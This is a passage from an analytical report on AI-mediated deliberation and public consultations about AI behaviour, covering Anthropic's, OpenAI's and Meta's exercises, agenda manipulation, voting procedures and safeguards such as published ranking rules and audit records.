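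In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whose moral views it includes. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) extend the criticism to the wider hope that technology can repair citizens' assemblies.

In their 2026 paper, the developers answer that common ground is what people accept for the purposes of a conversation. It need not be a shared opinion, and may include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They describe the machine's output as a proposal that people can criticise or reject, not a binding policy. In their surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

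This answers the claim that the machine has to invent a single opinion for everyone. It doesn't fully answer the worry about hidden conflict, because the system selects statements based on endorsement. A draft that states a disagreement will win only if people rank it above one that glosses over the disagreement. The developers warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might lead to short, bland statements. Habermolt's winning statements already lean that way, averaging 2.2 and 1.5 on its judges' scale, where a 2 means a direction without specifics.

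Bland statements also leave the decision to whoever interprets them. People on both sides of a tax dispute could endorse the sentence "taxes should be fair and pay for good services". Officials would then decide what counts as fair, and could claim the group's support for either side's policy.

As one remedy, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a score that rises with endorsement, coverage of the main groups of opinion, and inclusion of minorities, and falls when a draft omits important critiques. Each draft would also need a line naming unresolved conflicts.

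Choosing the weights in such a score is another way to choose the winner. Suppose a bland draft scores 0.9 for endorsement and 0.4 for coverage, while a franker one scores 0.7 and 0.8. The bland draft wins by 0.80 to 0.72 if endorsement counts for 80 per cent of the total, but the franker one wins by 0.75 to 0.65 if endorsement and coverage count equally. Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for the weights before the deliberation begins.

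### Are human facilitators any better?

People who write summaries also choose what to leave out. In the comparison with the Habermas Machine, outside raters thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to reflect the writer's own opinion. This favours the machine, but the mediators were not professionals and their groups had no chance to criticise the statements, so experienced facilitators might do better.

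Human mediators also seem to have moved opinion, since members' views converged much as they did with the AI when a group preferred the human's statement. This suggests that the convergence comes from having a mediator, human or AI, that collects everyone's views privately and drafts a shared text.

Face-to-face meetings have distortions too. Enríquez and colleagues observe that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and tend to exclude shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. A written process with an AI mediator gives everyone the same space, though it still favours people who write well.

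The errors of people and models may differ most when somebody combines many summaries. In an assembly with 20 tables, each human note-taker might misstate support for a plan by five percentage points in a random direction. These errors mostly cancel out, so the average across all the tables is typically off by about one point. If one model takes the notes at every table and always overstates support by three points, it is more accurate than the human note-taker at each table, but the average is still off by three points.

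Using several models might not help much, because the 18 summarisers had nearly the same bias against unusual opinions, and Habermolt's agents resembled one another wherever they ran. Human note-takers may share biases too, especially if the same convener trained them. Their errors would then cancel out less than in this example.

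## Who shapes the result when the public is asked how AI should behave?

Several AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. In most of these exercises, the company that the answers would bind also wrote the question, chose the software, decided how much agreement was enough and picked which results to adopt. It also had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the people it consulted could not vote it out, as residents can with a council that consults them about a road.

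### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and these picks steer the training. Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to use Polis to propose and vote on replacements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step, and Anthropic's 2023 post of the same name lists alternatives the team considered.

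| Step | What the team did | What it disclosed or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Recruited 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and geography | Considered recruiting through adverts or AI affinity groups |
| Screening | Admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it | Pilots without screening drew off-topic statements |
| Seed statements | Wrote 21, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution | Pilots without seeds confused people; no test of different seeds |
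| Moderation | Cut 1,127 submissions to 275 | Published the criteria and some examples |
| Duplicates | Merged similar statements by hand | Considered keeping them, and was unsure it had chosen rightly |
| Threshold | Kept the 95 ideas with the most agreement across groups | Considered weighting statements by support |
| Translation | Reworded statements as "Choose the response that..." | Considered a template that kept the original words |
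| Training | Used the same prompts as for Anthropic's own constitution | Called this "likely a mistake" |

Huang and colleagues limited their sample to people who had talked about generative AI in the past month and read about it in the past four months. They assumed that this would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but that criterion is much easier to meet. People who paid no attention to AI had no say in the rules, though the technology may affect them too.

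The team also thought the seed statements were unlikely to have mattered, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. The published lists give some reason to doubt this, because at least nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable among the 75 final principles, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants might have come up with many of these ideas anyway, such as the widely shared view that a chatbot should not endorse torture. Finding out whether the seeds affected the result would require a second run with different ones.

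The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, so moderation was somewhat independent of the company. But the two organisations had agreed to exclude anything that a change to the constitution could not achieve. One excluded statement would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI, which concerns access to the product rather than what the model says. Under this criterion, the public could not have produced a rule about who can use the model or whether the company should release it.

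### From votes to a trained model

The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and kept the same number from the public's statements. This made the two models easier to compare and the training less risky, but it also meant that the length of Anthropic's document determined how much of the public's input was kept.

Polis had divided participants into two groups, and its consensus score multiplies the two groups' agreement rates. The lowest-scoring idea to qualify scored 0.723, which is equivalent to about 85 per cent agreement in each group. Qualifying therefore took far more than majority support, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. A statement that 80 per cent of each group supported would have scored 0.64 and failed. Because one group was nearly twice as large as the other, a statement could also have failed with the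 support of about 89 per cent of all participants, if everyone in the larger group but only 70 per cent of the smaller one agreed with it.

A threshold this high excludes contested questions. One seed statement would have put the common good above individual preferences and another would have put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither met it. The model still has to answer users who raise such questions, and Huang and colleagues left it to weigh conflicting principles itself.

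Merging duplicate statements affected how much weight each idea got in training. Twelve statements about accuracy and honesty became eight, while three about racism and sexism became one. Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of "harmless". Translating the public's statements into principles then turned rules into comparisons between responses. "AI should never control humans" became part of a principle to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which a domineering response can satisfy if the alternative is more domineering.

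Training involved choices that no participant saw. Early versions of the model answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses, and the team fixed this by reducing the weight of the harmlessness data. In language and maths, the final model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how far such models follow any specific principle.

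The public's model was a research experiment, not a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited this research.

### OpenAI's survey and its Model Spec

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said the experiments would not bind its decisions. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the company's pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project, in which members of the US public ranked the risks of AI. OpenAI then set up a team to collect public feedback and build it into its systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*.

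That team's main exercise concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, they ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

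It is hard to tell how much of this agreement is due to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the text. It might have matched people's rankings nearly as well without the Spec, just as the digital twins scored nearly as well without any information about the person. Running the model without the Spec would have tested this, but OpenAI's published results don't include that comparison.

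OpenAI dealt with the disagreements in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher proposed changes and a model checked them against people's written reasons. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

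LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt two preferences, one for tailored political content and one for erotica for adults. OpenAI was concerned that permissive rules might enable mass manipulation. It also noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Both concerns are serious, but the second is partly a result of the study's design, because OpenAI had not asked participants to weigh children's safety against other goals.

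### Turning disagreement into a checklist

In January 2026, OpenAI returned to the same data in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which used participants' ratings and comments to build lists of criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. For each prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. They could also add their own criteria, but nobody else rated those.

In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people rated a ready-made criterion, the multiplier is 2, so an average rating of 5 gives it a weight of 10. Even with the maximum rating, a participant's own criterion can't weigh more than 10. Giving more weight to criteria that more people rated is reasonable, but here the survey's design determined which criteria those were.

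A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list has one criterion for leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another for including relevant Islamic context. The shorter list drops both. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

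In a follow-up study, the two versions predicted the crowd's average ranking of responses about equally well. That suggests shortening the list did little harm if the goal is to please people on average. It doesn't show how much worse the shorter list served people in the minority, because averaging the rankings had already diluted their views.

### Meta's community forums

Meta's forums use deliberative polling, which surveys participants before and after their discussions. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers an October 2023 event at which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. The share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, a difference of about 18 people, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted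 opinion on AI*. A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether participants changed their minds because of the facts or because of how the organisers presented them.

The next forum on AI, in October 2024, shows how a question can limit the answers. According to Stanford's announcement, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, one of the forum's two main questions was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". People could ask for limits on such agents, but the question assumed that companies should build them.

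In November 2025 Meta joined with Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies to consult 503 people in the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants were wary of using agents for risky medical or financial tasks, but more open to them if users had to give final approval. A deliberative poll measures how many people hold each view but sets no threshold for acting on it, so the companies decide how much support is enough. Meta's account of the forum, updated in March 2026, names no decision that followed and no preference that the companies declined to adopt. Meta has promised to report periodically on how its forums affect its decisions.

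### Agents that stand in for the public

Each of these exercises reached at most about 1,500 people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to include many more. As on Habermolt, AI agents interview people and then speak for them, but here the agents argue with one another in a group while another model drafts the policy. The researchers are affiliated with Google DeepMind.

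The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then switched to a task that forces a conflict: dividing a budget among four priorities.

To find out what gives an agent influence, they ran 5,947 of these budget discussions and measured how much the final budget overlapped with the one the agent's simulated person wanted. If someone wants a 40/30/20/10 split and the group chooses 25/25/25/25, the overlap is 80 per cent. An agent had more influence if its person told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact numbers. Speaking later also helped, as did running on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the other four models. Telling the agent to argue more analytically made no clear difference.

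These results suggest new ways to steer a decision. A convener who has read the interviews could let the agents with favourable views speak last, or limit messages to a length that suits one side. Users could also manipulate the process by telling their agents to be stubborn. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets as a remedy but have not tested them.

In the part of the study with real people, 746 Americans each tried three processes. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part in person. That figure matches one questionnaire's results, but the same calculation gives 58 per cent using the standardised scores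 from the direct comparison and 40 per cent using ratings made during the processes.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but this doesn't show that the agents said what the participants would have said in the discussion. People who took part directly changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, so an agent that sticks to the interview may defend a view that its user would have abandoned. The other four members of each participant's group were simulated, so the study can't show how well agents would settle a dispute among real people.

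### Baum's three decisions

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines a problem with all attempts to align AI with the values of society. Somebody has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The public cannot make these decisions first, because nobody knows what the public wants until someone has made them. Designers usually have several defensible options, so they can pick the one that gives the result they want.

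Baum uses "manipulation" more broadly, for any act that shifts society's combined values in the direction the actor wants. This includes teaching ethics, which Baum regards as good. It also includes murder, because a group could kill those who disagree with it and so gain more influence over an AI system that follows the values of everyone alive. Baum concludes that distinguishing good manipulation from bad requires an ethical standard that cannot itself come from combining people's values.

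Applied to Anthropic's experiment, the three decisions look like this:

| Decision | Anthropic's choice | Another defensible choice | Can outsiders test the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | US adults who followed news about AI | All US adults, or users worldwide | Only by recruiting new people |
| How to measure views | Votes on short general rules | Rankings of example responses, as OpenAI used | Only by running a new study |
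| How to combine views | The 95 ideas with the most agreement across both groups | Every idea with majority support | Yes, from the published votes |

There is no sign that the team chose any of these options to get a particular result. It published its data and code, explained its reasons and admitted mistakes. But outsiders can use the published votes to check only the last decision, and those votes include none from people excluded by the screening questions. Huang and colleagues suggested that future work should test how much such choices affect the outcome, which remains unknown for this experiment.

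### Constraint or endorsement?

One defense of these exercises is that even a flawed consultation constrains a company more than none would. Previously, a small number of employees wrote the rules for their companies' models, and outsiders had little to hold them to. Publishing the public's votes gives critics specific evidence, and most of the criticisms above rely on details that Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered. A company that publishes the public's preference and then rejects it also has to explain why.

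The opposite view is that a company controlling the procedure can obtain endorsement for what it already planned. Baum compares this to the sham elections that authoritarian governments use to appear legitimate. A company can get a similar benefit without falsifying anything, by asking how people want a product to work but not whether they want it, or by choosing a measure on which the public mostly agrees with the company's existing rules.

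The comparison with sham elections goes too far for Anthropic and OpenAI, since a government running one would be unlikely to publish the ballots or list the demands it had refused. Meta's forums are harder to assess without knowing what the company did with the results. But all three companies kept the power to reject the public's requests, and the known changes were modest. Anthropic added a principle on disability rights, and OpenAI revised its wording on political content, as OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) shows. The evidence that public input constrains these companies would be stronger if one of them had made a burdensome change that the public requested and the company had opposed.

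## Which changes to the procedure limit manipulation?

An organisation that runs a consultation can limit its own power over the result by fixing some choices in advance, making others at random, and handing the rest to participants or another body. Each measure removes a particular way of influencing the result, but the organisation may still have another that is just as effective.

### Fixing the rules before the votes

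The housing co-operative's secretary could make any of three plans win because she could read the ballots before choosing a counting rule. If she has to announce the rule first, she can only guess which plan it will help. A convener using AI has more to announce: the question, the deadline for new options, the version of the model and its prompts, the routing rule, the threshold for merging similar statements, the length of the final list, and the counting rule. A convener who leaves even one of these open may still be able to change the winner. If software can predict votes from written opinions, the convener has to announce these choices before people start writing.

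Some settings have to stay secret temporarily, such as those of a spam filter that people could evade if they knew them. The convener can still lock these settings in before the vote with a cryptographic commitment. She combines them with a long random number, runs the result through a function that turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. After the vote she reveals the settings and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) names the two properties this relies on: the code reveals nothing about the settings, and she cannot later pass off different settings as the original ones. She could still publish codes for several versions and reveal only the one that suits her, so participants need a public record of every code she issues.

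Voters can use commitments too. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that review entries in a shared knowledge base, no reviewer sees another's vote before voting closes. The software running the discussion can withhold the votes, or each reviewer can publish a coded vote and reveal it later. If the convener runs the software, only coded votes prevent her from watching the count and adjusting whatever she still controls. However, coded votes require voters to return and reveal their votes, which some will forget to do.

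Publishing individual votes afterwards lets outsiders check the count but can expose voters to retaliation. *Deliberative Curation* suggests a compromise in which votes stay anonymous but each voter can verify that the system counted their vote correctly. Open ballots also made chairs stronger in Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment, which is another reason to keep votes secret.

Rules set in advance can still be unfair. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) describes a setter who fixes her agenda in advance and still gets her second choice, even though a majority prefers the status quo to it. The paper is an earlier version of the one behind the four-option example.

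### Leaving the order to chance

When a group votes on options in sequence, a public draw can decide the order. In the three-voter cycle, each option then wins a third of the time, whether the voters are sincere or strategic. The result is as arbitrary as before, but the chair no longer chooses it.

Whoever controls the list of options can still choose the winner. C wins a third of the time against A and B, but if B is left off the list, C beats A by 2 to 1 in any order.

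Choosing the order at random also can't fix a weak voting procedure. In the earlier group of five sincere voters, the Condorcet winner lost under the successive procedure whenever it came first, so it would still lose a third of the time with a random order. Switching to the amendment procedure would help that group more than randomizing the order.

The draw has to happen once, in public, after the list of options closes. A chair who can secretly redraw has a 70 per cent chance of getting the result she wants from the three-voter cycle within three draws.

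The order in which people view options on a screen can also affect a single vote. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) analyses approval votes in which each person's judgment of an option may depend on the order of presentation. A planner who controls that order can influence the result even though the count happens only after everyone has voted. The software can randomize the order separately for each participant, so that the advantages roughly even out in a large group, but in a panel of five, one option may still benefit by chance.

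A lottery can also choose the proposer. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) studies a procedure in which a randomly chosen member makes a proposal in each round. The group votes between that proposal and the previous round's winner, and only the final winner takes effect.

Suppose a town spends 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and its residents' ideals are spread evenly along the scale, with the median at 5. A permanent agenda setter who wants 9 can get almost 8. With two rounds and random proposers, a first proposer who wants 9 does better to propose 5, which no majority will vote to change. If she proposes 8, the next proposer can move the result anywhere between 2 and 8. The result would still be 5 on average, but it could end up much further from 9.

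In the model, people's dissatisfaction grows faster than the distance between the outcome and their ideal, so the first proposer avoids the gamble. Two rounds are enough to reach the median voter's ideal when opinion is fairly balanced, and six rounds reach it at least 96.8 per cent of the time for every distribution the model covers. Gersbach and Valkanova assume a very large group whose opinions are publicly known and vary along a single dimension, and they leave majority cycles to future work. They suggest that a citizens' assembly could have two randomly chosen groups draft rival proposals. A lottery among AI agents might achieve less, because agents like those on Habermolt, which wrote similar opinions, could make much the same proposal whichever one was chosen.

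### Letting participants add and amend options

Drawing the order by lot doesn't help if a popular option is missing from the list. If participants can add options, the setter no longer controls the list. In the town, any resident could then move to amend 7.9 to 5, and in the discussion of the voting age, the fifth member could have proposed the local trial herself. Kormendi and Plott's committees stayed much closer to the predicted result when everyone could propose amendments.

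The participants must have the right to make proposals. Ali and colleagues found that their agenda setter did just as well under a procedure called an "open rule", but she still made all the proposals.

Adding an option also differs from amending one. Grossi notes that Polis treats every contribution as independent, while the platform LiquidFeedback lets people link a contribution to an earlier one they want to improve. A Polis participant who wants to soften a statement has to submit a new one and hope the same people see both.

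Open amendment produces more statements to read, more near-copies and the occasional wrecking amendment. It also makes counting harder, because every new statement leaves the earlier rankings incomplete. Low and colleagues built Habermolt without rounds or an automatic end, but the person who created a deliberation can close it. If the leading statement keeps changing, the creator can pick the winner by choosing when to close. An announced deadline for new statements, followed by a fixed period for ranking them, would remove that power. Anyone who submitted a statement just before the deadline would still have an advantage, because nobody could submit another in response.

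### Separating proposal, advice and decision

A convener can also give the work to separate bodies, with one drafting the question and the options, another hearing the arguments, and a third deciding. The drafters could then no longer respond to each vote with a new proposal, as Ali and colleagues' flexible setter does. Three bodies take more time and money than one, and the later bodies depend on what the earlier ones hand over, often a summary. Separation achieves little if one organisation appoints all three or writes their instructions. For example, a non-profit moderated the statements for Anthropic's public constitution, but it and Anthropic had already agreed on what to exclude.

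In *Propose or Vote*, Gersbach (2025) separates proposing from voting within a single group. Any member may make a proposal, but members who do so give up their vote. When the options lie on one dimension and the group has an odd number of members, the median member can propose her ideal option while everyone else keeps their vote. Anyone who proposed a different option would give up their vote, and their proposal would be defeated by hers.

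The procedure can fail when the number of members is even. Suppose four members want −4, −3, 3 and 4, and the two extreme members make proposals. The two moderates split their votes evenly, and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. Neither moderate gains by proposing, because that would remove the only vote against the opposite extreme. Gersbach would fix this by adding an artificial voter whose preferred option is drawn at random, and by holding a series of votes if there are several proposals. He knows of no institution that uses the full procedure. The nearest parallels include the Speaker of the UK House of Commons, who may propose procedural motions but votes only to break a tie.

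Designers of AI tools propose a similar division between software and people. *Votiverse* (2026) proposes a platform for group decisions in which AI systems gather evidence and people judge it. Systems from several providers work in parallel, and an organisation can replace any of them. Zaghouani likewise requires that AI facilitate a deliberation but never decide it. This separation is hard to maintain when the software also writes the summary people use to decide. Using several providers' systems can catch errors that individual systems make, but not a bias they share, such as the one against unusual opinions in all 18 of the summarising models tested earlier.

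### Keeping the status quo in the final vote

A setter who proposes one change after another can leave a group with an option that every voter likes less than the original status quo. A final vote between the surviving option and that status quo prevents this. In Ali and colleagues' four-option example, such a setter gets W, although all three voters prefer the status quo, Z. Only Y could beat Z in a final vote, so the setter would have to settle for Y, her third choice.

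Putting the status quo in the last vote gives it an advantage. Suppose A is in force in the three-voter cycle, and the group votes first between B and C, then between the winner and A. If people vote sincerely, B beats C and then loses to A, so A stays in force even though two of the three voters prefer C to A.

It also offers no protection against a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The town's residents could already choose between 7.9 and the status quo of 2, and they accepted 7.9 because 2 was worse. Whoever decides what happens if the group rejects a proposal can therefore steer the group towards accepting it.

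Many AI consultations don't let participants vote between the proposed result and the status quo. Participants using the Habermas Machine could vote on whether to issue the winning statement or none at all, and OpenAI could have asked its participants to choose between the old and new wording of the Model Spec.

### Publishing the rule that selects arguments

All these safeguards assume that people know the arguments before they vote, but in a large consultation, software decides which arguments each person reads. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) argue in *Rules Before Oracles* that a binding public vote should use only a published rule that any participant can recompute. They set out seven criteria, each with a test.

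| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same evidence and settings give the same list | Run the rule twice |
| Evidence locality | A score depends only on the argument and a defined set of neighbours | Change a distant argument and see whether the score moves |
| Author blindness | It makes no difference who wrote an argument | Shuffle the authors |
| Semantic abstinence | The rule does not read the text | Replace each text with a code |
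| Reproducibility | The archive contains enough to rebuild any list | Rebuild an old one |
| Contestability | Every score splits into parts that people can check | List the parts and add them up |
| Configurability | Each voter controls the settings | Compare two voters' lists |

A machine-learning system that ranks arguments would fail at least four of these, no matter how good its rankings were. Syed and colleagues compare this to the secret ballot, which people defend for reasons other than accuracy.

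Their own rule starts with an argument's endorsements, meaning the number of voters who cited it when they voted. It then adds a share of the endorsements of any argument that this one supports or rebuts. With a share of one half, their example of a vote on extending night buses gives these scores:

| Argument in favour | Endorsements | Link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 23:00 | 46 | None | 46 |
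| Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes | 31 | Rebuts an objection with 9 | 35.5 |
| The same vehicles can run at night for little extra | 12 | Rebuts an objection with 39 | 31.5 |
| Shift workers mostly have low incomes | 4 | Supports the argument with 46 | 27 |
| Fewer cars at night means lower emissions | 3 | None | 3 |

If there is room for two arguments, voters see the first two. The links help people find answers to popular objections, but they are easy to exploit. Someone could submit a new argument with no endorsements and claim that it supports the top argument and rebuts the top objection. It would score 23 + 19.5 = 42.5 and take second place.

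The defence is to multiply each link by the number of different people who assert it, divided by the number of voters on the side whose argument it points to. If the 96 supporters and 78 opponents in this example each endorsed one argument, two links from a single author would add only about 0.5 points.

Syed and colleagues tested the rule in about 17,000 simulated votes, most of them with 1,000 artificial voters. Each side had 30 possible reasons, and each voter saw up to 20 arguments per side. Coverage is the share of the available reasons that appeared in those arguments. The rule's average coverage was 0.81. This was below the ceiling set by a method that reads every argument's labels, by 0.035 according to the paper's abstract and 0.031 according to its detailed results.

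Most of the missing coverage came from reasons that nobody had submitted when the early voters voted, not from ranking. These late reasons lowered coverage by 0.163, on a scale where full coverage is 1. A convener could avoid much of this by collecting arguments before voting opens, though the process would take longer.

The researchers then added coalitions that flooded the vote with arguments repeating the same two reasons.

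| Share of voters in the coalition | Coverage, links count in full | Coverage, links weighted by authors | Coverage, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The abstract reports that coverage falls from 0.81 to 0.34, or to 0.44 with the author weighting. In the detailed results, the 0.34 comes from a coalition of 15 per cent and the 0.44 from one of 20 per cent. With a 15 per cent coalition, the weighting raises coverage from 0.34 to 0.52, so the defence works better than the abstract suggests. A coalition can try to get around the weighting by having many members assert the same links, but this leaves fewer members to submit copies, and coverage recovers.

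Random selection covered as many reasons as the rule when there was no attack, and more than the rule when there was one. This is because the coalition inflates endorsements, which the rule uses and random selection does not. Syed and colleagues respond that coverage doesn't account for the order in which people read the arguments. Against the largest coalition, the first five arguments covered 32% of the reasons under the rule and 19% under random selection, a difference that matters if people stop reading early.

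Syed and colleagues also measured how much of the available endorsement each list captured, and the rule scored higher, 0.55 to 0.17. That comparison is less persuasive, because a rule that ranks by endorsements should do well on a measure that counts them. The rule may also keep popular arguments popular, since people can endorse only what they have seen, and a new argument with no endorsements or links scores zero. They acknowledge that they did not examine whether the rule disadvantages minorities. Reserving some places for a public random draw might help, but they did not test that combination.

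The simulated voters never changed their opinions, and they chose which arguments to endorse by how closely the wording matched their own views. The simulations therefore test how the rule works under those assumptions and cannot predict how much coverage real people would get. They also assume that nobody can vote twice. The defence fails if a coalition can create fake accounts and use them to add endorsements.

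Two of the criteria have drawbacks. A rule that cannot process text can't use the similarity measures that some clone-robust methods need to recognise copies by their content. Letting voters choose their own settings changes little if most of them keep the default, which they may well do, since few Habermolt users ever revised what their agents wrote.

### Guaranteeing each group a place

A published rule for choosing statements can still leave out the views of a large minority. Suppose a council will read three statements from 12 residents. Eight residents approve only of the same three statements about buses, and the other four approve only of one about cycle lanes. If the rule picks the three most popular statements, all three will be about buses.

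Justified representation rules this out. The four cyclists are a third of the residents, which is enough to fill one of the three places, so the council has to read their statement. But a list with one statement on buses, one on cycling and one that nobody likes would also satisfy the requirement.

Balanced justified representation excludes that list. It assigns four residents to each statement and requires that, whenever four residents all approve of some statement, at least one of them is assigned a statement they approve of. The unpopular statement would be assigned to four bus supporters, so another bus statement has to replace it.

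Generative social choice, a framework that Sara Fish and colleagues published in 2024, extends this guarantee to statements nobody has written yet. A language model writes the statement that would best satisfy some group of four residents. The procedure sets those four aside, then repeats the step with the remaining eight and again with the last four. The guarantee holds if the model finds the best statement each time and correctly predicts what people think of it. Real models make mistakes at both, and a convener who chooses the model still has some influence over the drafts.

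These guarantees also depend on the length of the list. If the council decides to read only two statements, a group needs six members to be sure of a place, so the cyclists are no longer guaranteed one. The convener should therefore fix the length before seeing any votes.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared such rules on Americans' opinions about protests, collected through Remesh. They counted people as unrepresented if they approved of nothing on the list. On the two most divisive questions, the rules performed as follows:

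| Rule | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | Simple to explain | Represented people no better than random selection, and sometimes worse |
| Bridging (highest approval in the least favourable political group) | Most agreement across groups | Needs to know people's politics |
| Diversity (widest range of voting patterns) | Few near-duplicates | Guarantees no group a place |
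| Justified representation | Few people unrepresented on short lists | Leaves some places unconstrained |
| Balanced representation that avoids similar opinions | Usually the fewest people unrepresented on lists of two or three | Smaller advantage on longer lists |

The last rule, which the researchers proposed themselves, detects similar opinions from how people voted on them, without needing their text. But it only approximates the balanced guarantee, because exact checks take too long in large consultations.

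Two questions provide little evidence for choosing a rule. Participants had voted on only a few opinions each, so software estimated their other votes. The findings also held in data from a virtual UK citizens' assembly where every vote was known, so they are less likely to depend on those estimates. No rule was best on every measure, so a convener who tried them all could give a respectable reason for choosing almost any of them. The comparison is therefore most useful when the convener has to choose a rule before the opinions arrive.

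### Changing a rule after the start

Fixed rules can prevent a facilitator from correcting a mistranslated question or faulty software. For example, Polis used the wrong routing formula from March 2025 to July 2026, and a convener who had promised never to change the software would have had to keep the error. Syed and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that a published rule changes only when somebody changes it, whereas a machine-learning system may change every time someone retrains it. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published rule to see what was corrected, but the comparison doesn't settle whether the facilitator should have made the correction.

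One solution is to allow changes to the procedure only if the facilitator logs them and the participants approve. A log takes little effort to keep and would have supplied much of the information missing from Polis's exported data. Approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because participants may know which side a change favors. When Pliny asked the senate for a three-way count, the senators could already see the size of each camp, so those who expected to benefit had reason to agree.

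Participants should therefore decide on a change before anyone can see whom it helps, which is another reason to keep votes hidden until the end. The facilitator can remove a libellous statement immediately and ask for approval afterwards, before any results are out. If someone finds an error only after the count, the convener can publish the results under both the original and the corrected rule. If the winner is the same, the correction is harmless. If not, the group has to choose which result to accept knowing whom each one favours, and a body with no stake in the outcome would be better placed to decide.

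## How can outsiders detect manipulation, and who answers for it?

Suppose the housing co-operative announces that Plan B won under the Borda count. A member who sees only the announcement cannot tell whether the secretary chose that rule before the vote or after reading the ballots. Publishing the ballots would show that the result depended on the rule, since A wins under plurality and C wins under instant runoff, but it would not show why the secretary chose Borda.

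To detect manipulation, outsiders need to know what the convener did and when. The result may not reveal it, because an outrageous winner would raise suspicion and a careful manipulator aims for a result that most people can live with. Taking part doesn't help people detect it much either. More than half of the students in Plott and Merlob's experiment called the process fair in the version where the designer nearly always got the result he wanted.

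### The records an audit needs

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and settings, with the time of every change | Rerun the analysis, and check whether any change came after the votes |
| Exact version of each model | Separate the effect of a software update from the effect of a setting |
| Every statement each participant saw, in order | Check whether one side got more exposure |
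| Moderation decisions, with times, reasons and the rejected text | Compare how often each side's statements failed, before and after the convener could see results |
| Discarded drafts and trial runs | Find out whether the convener tried several versions and kept one |

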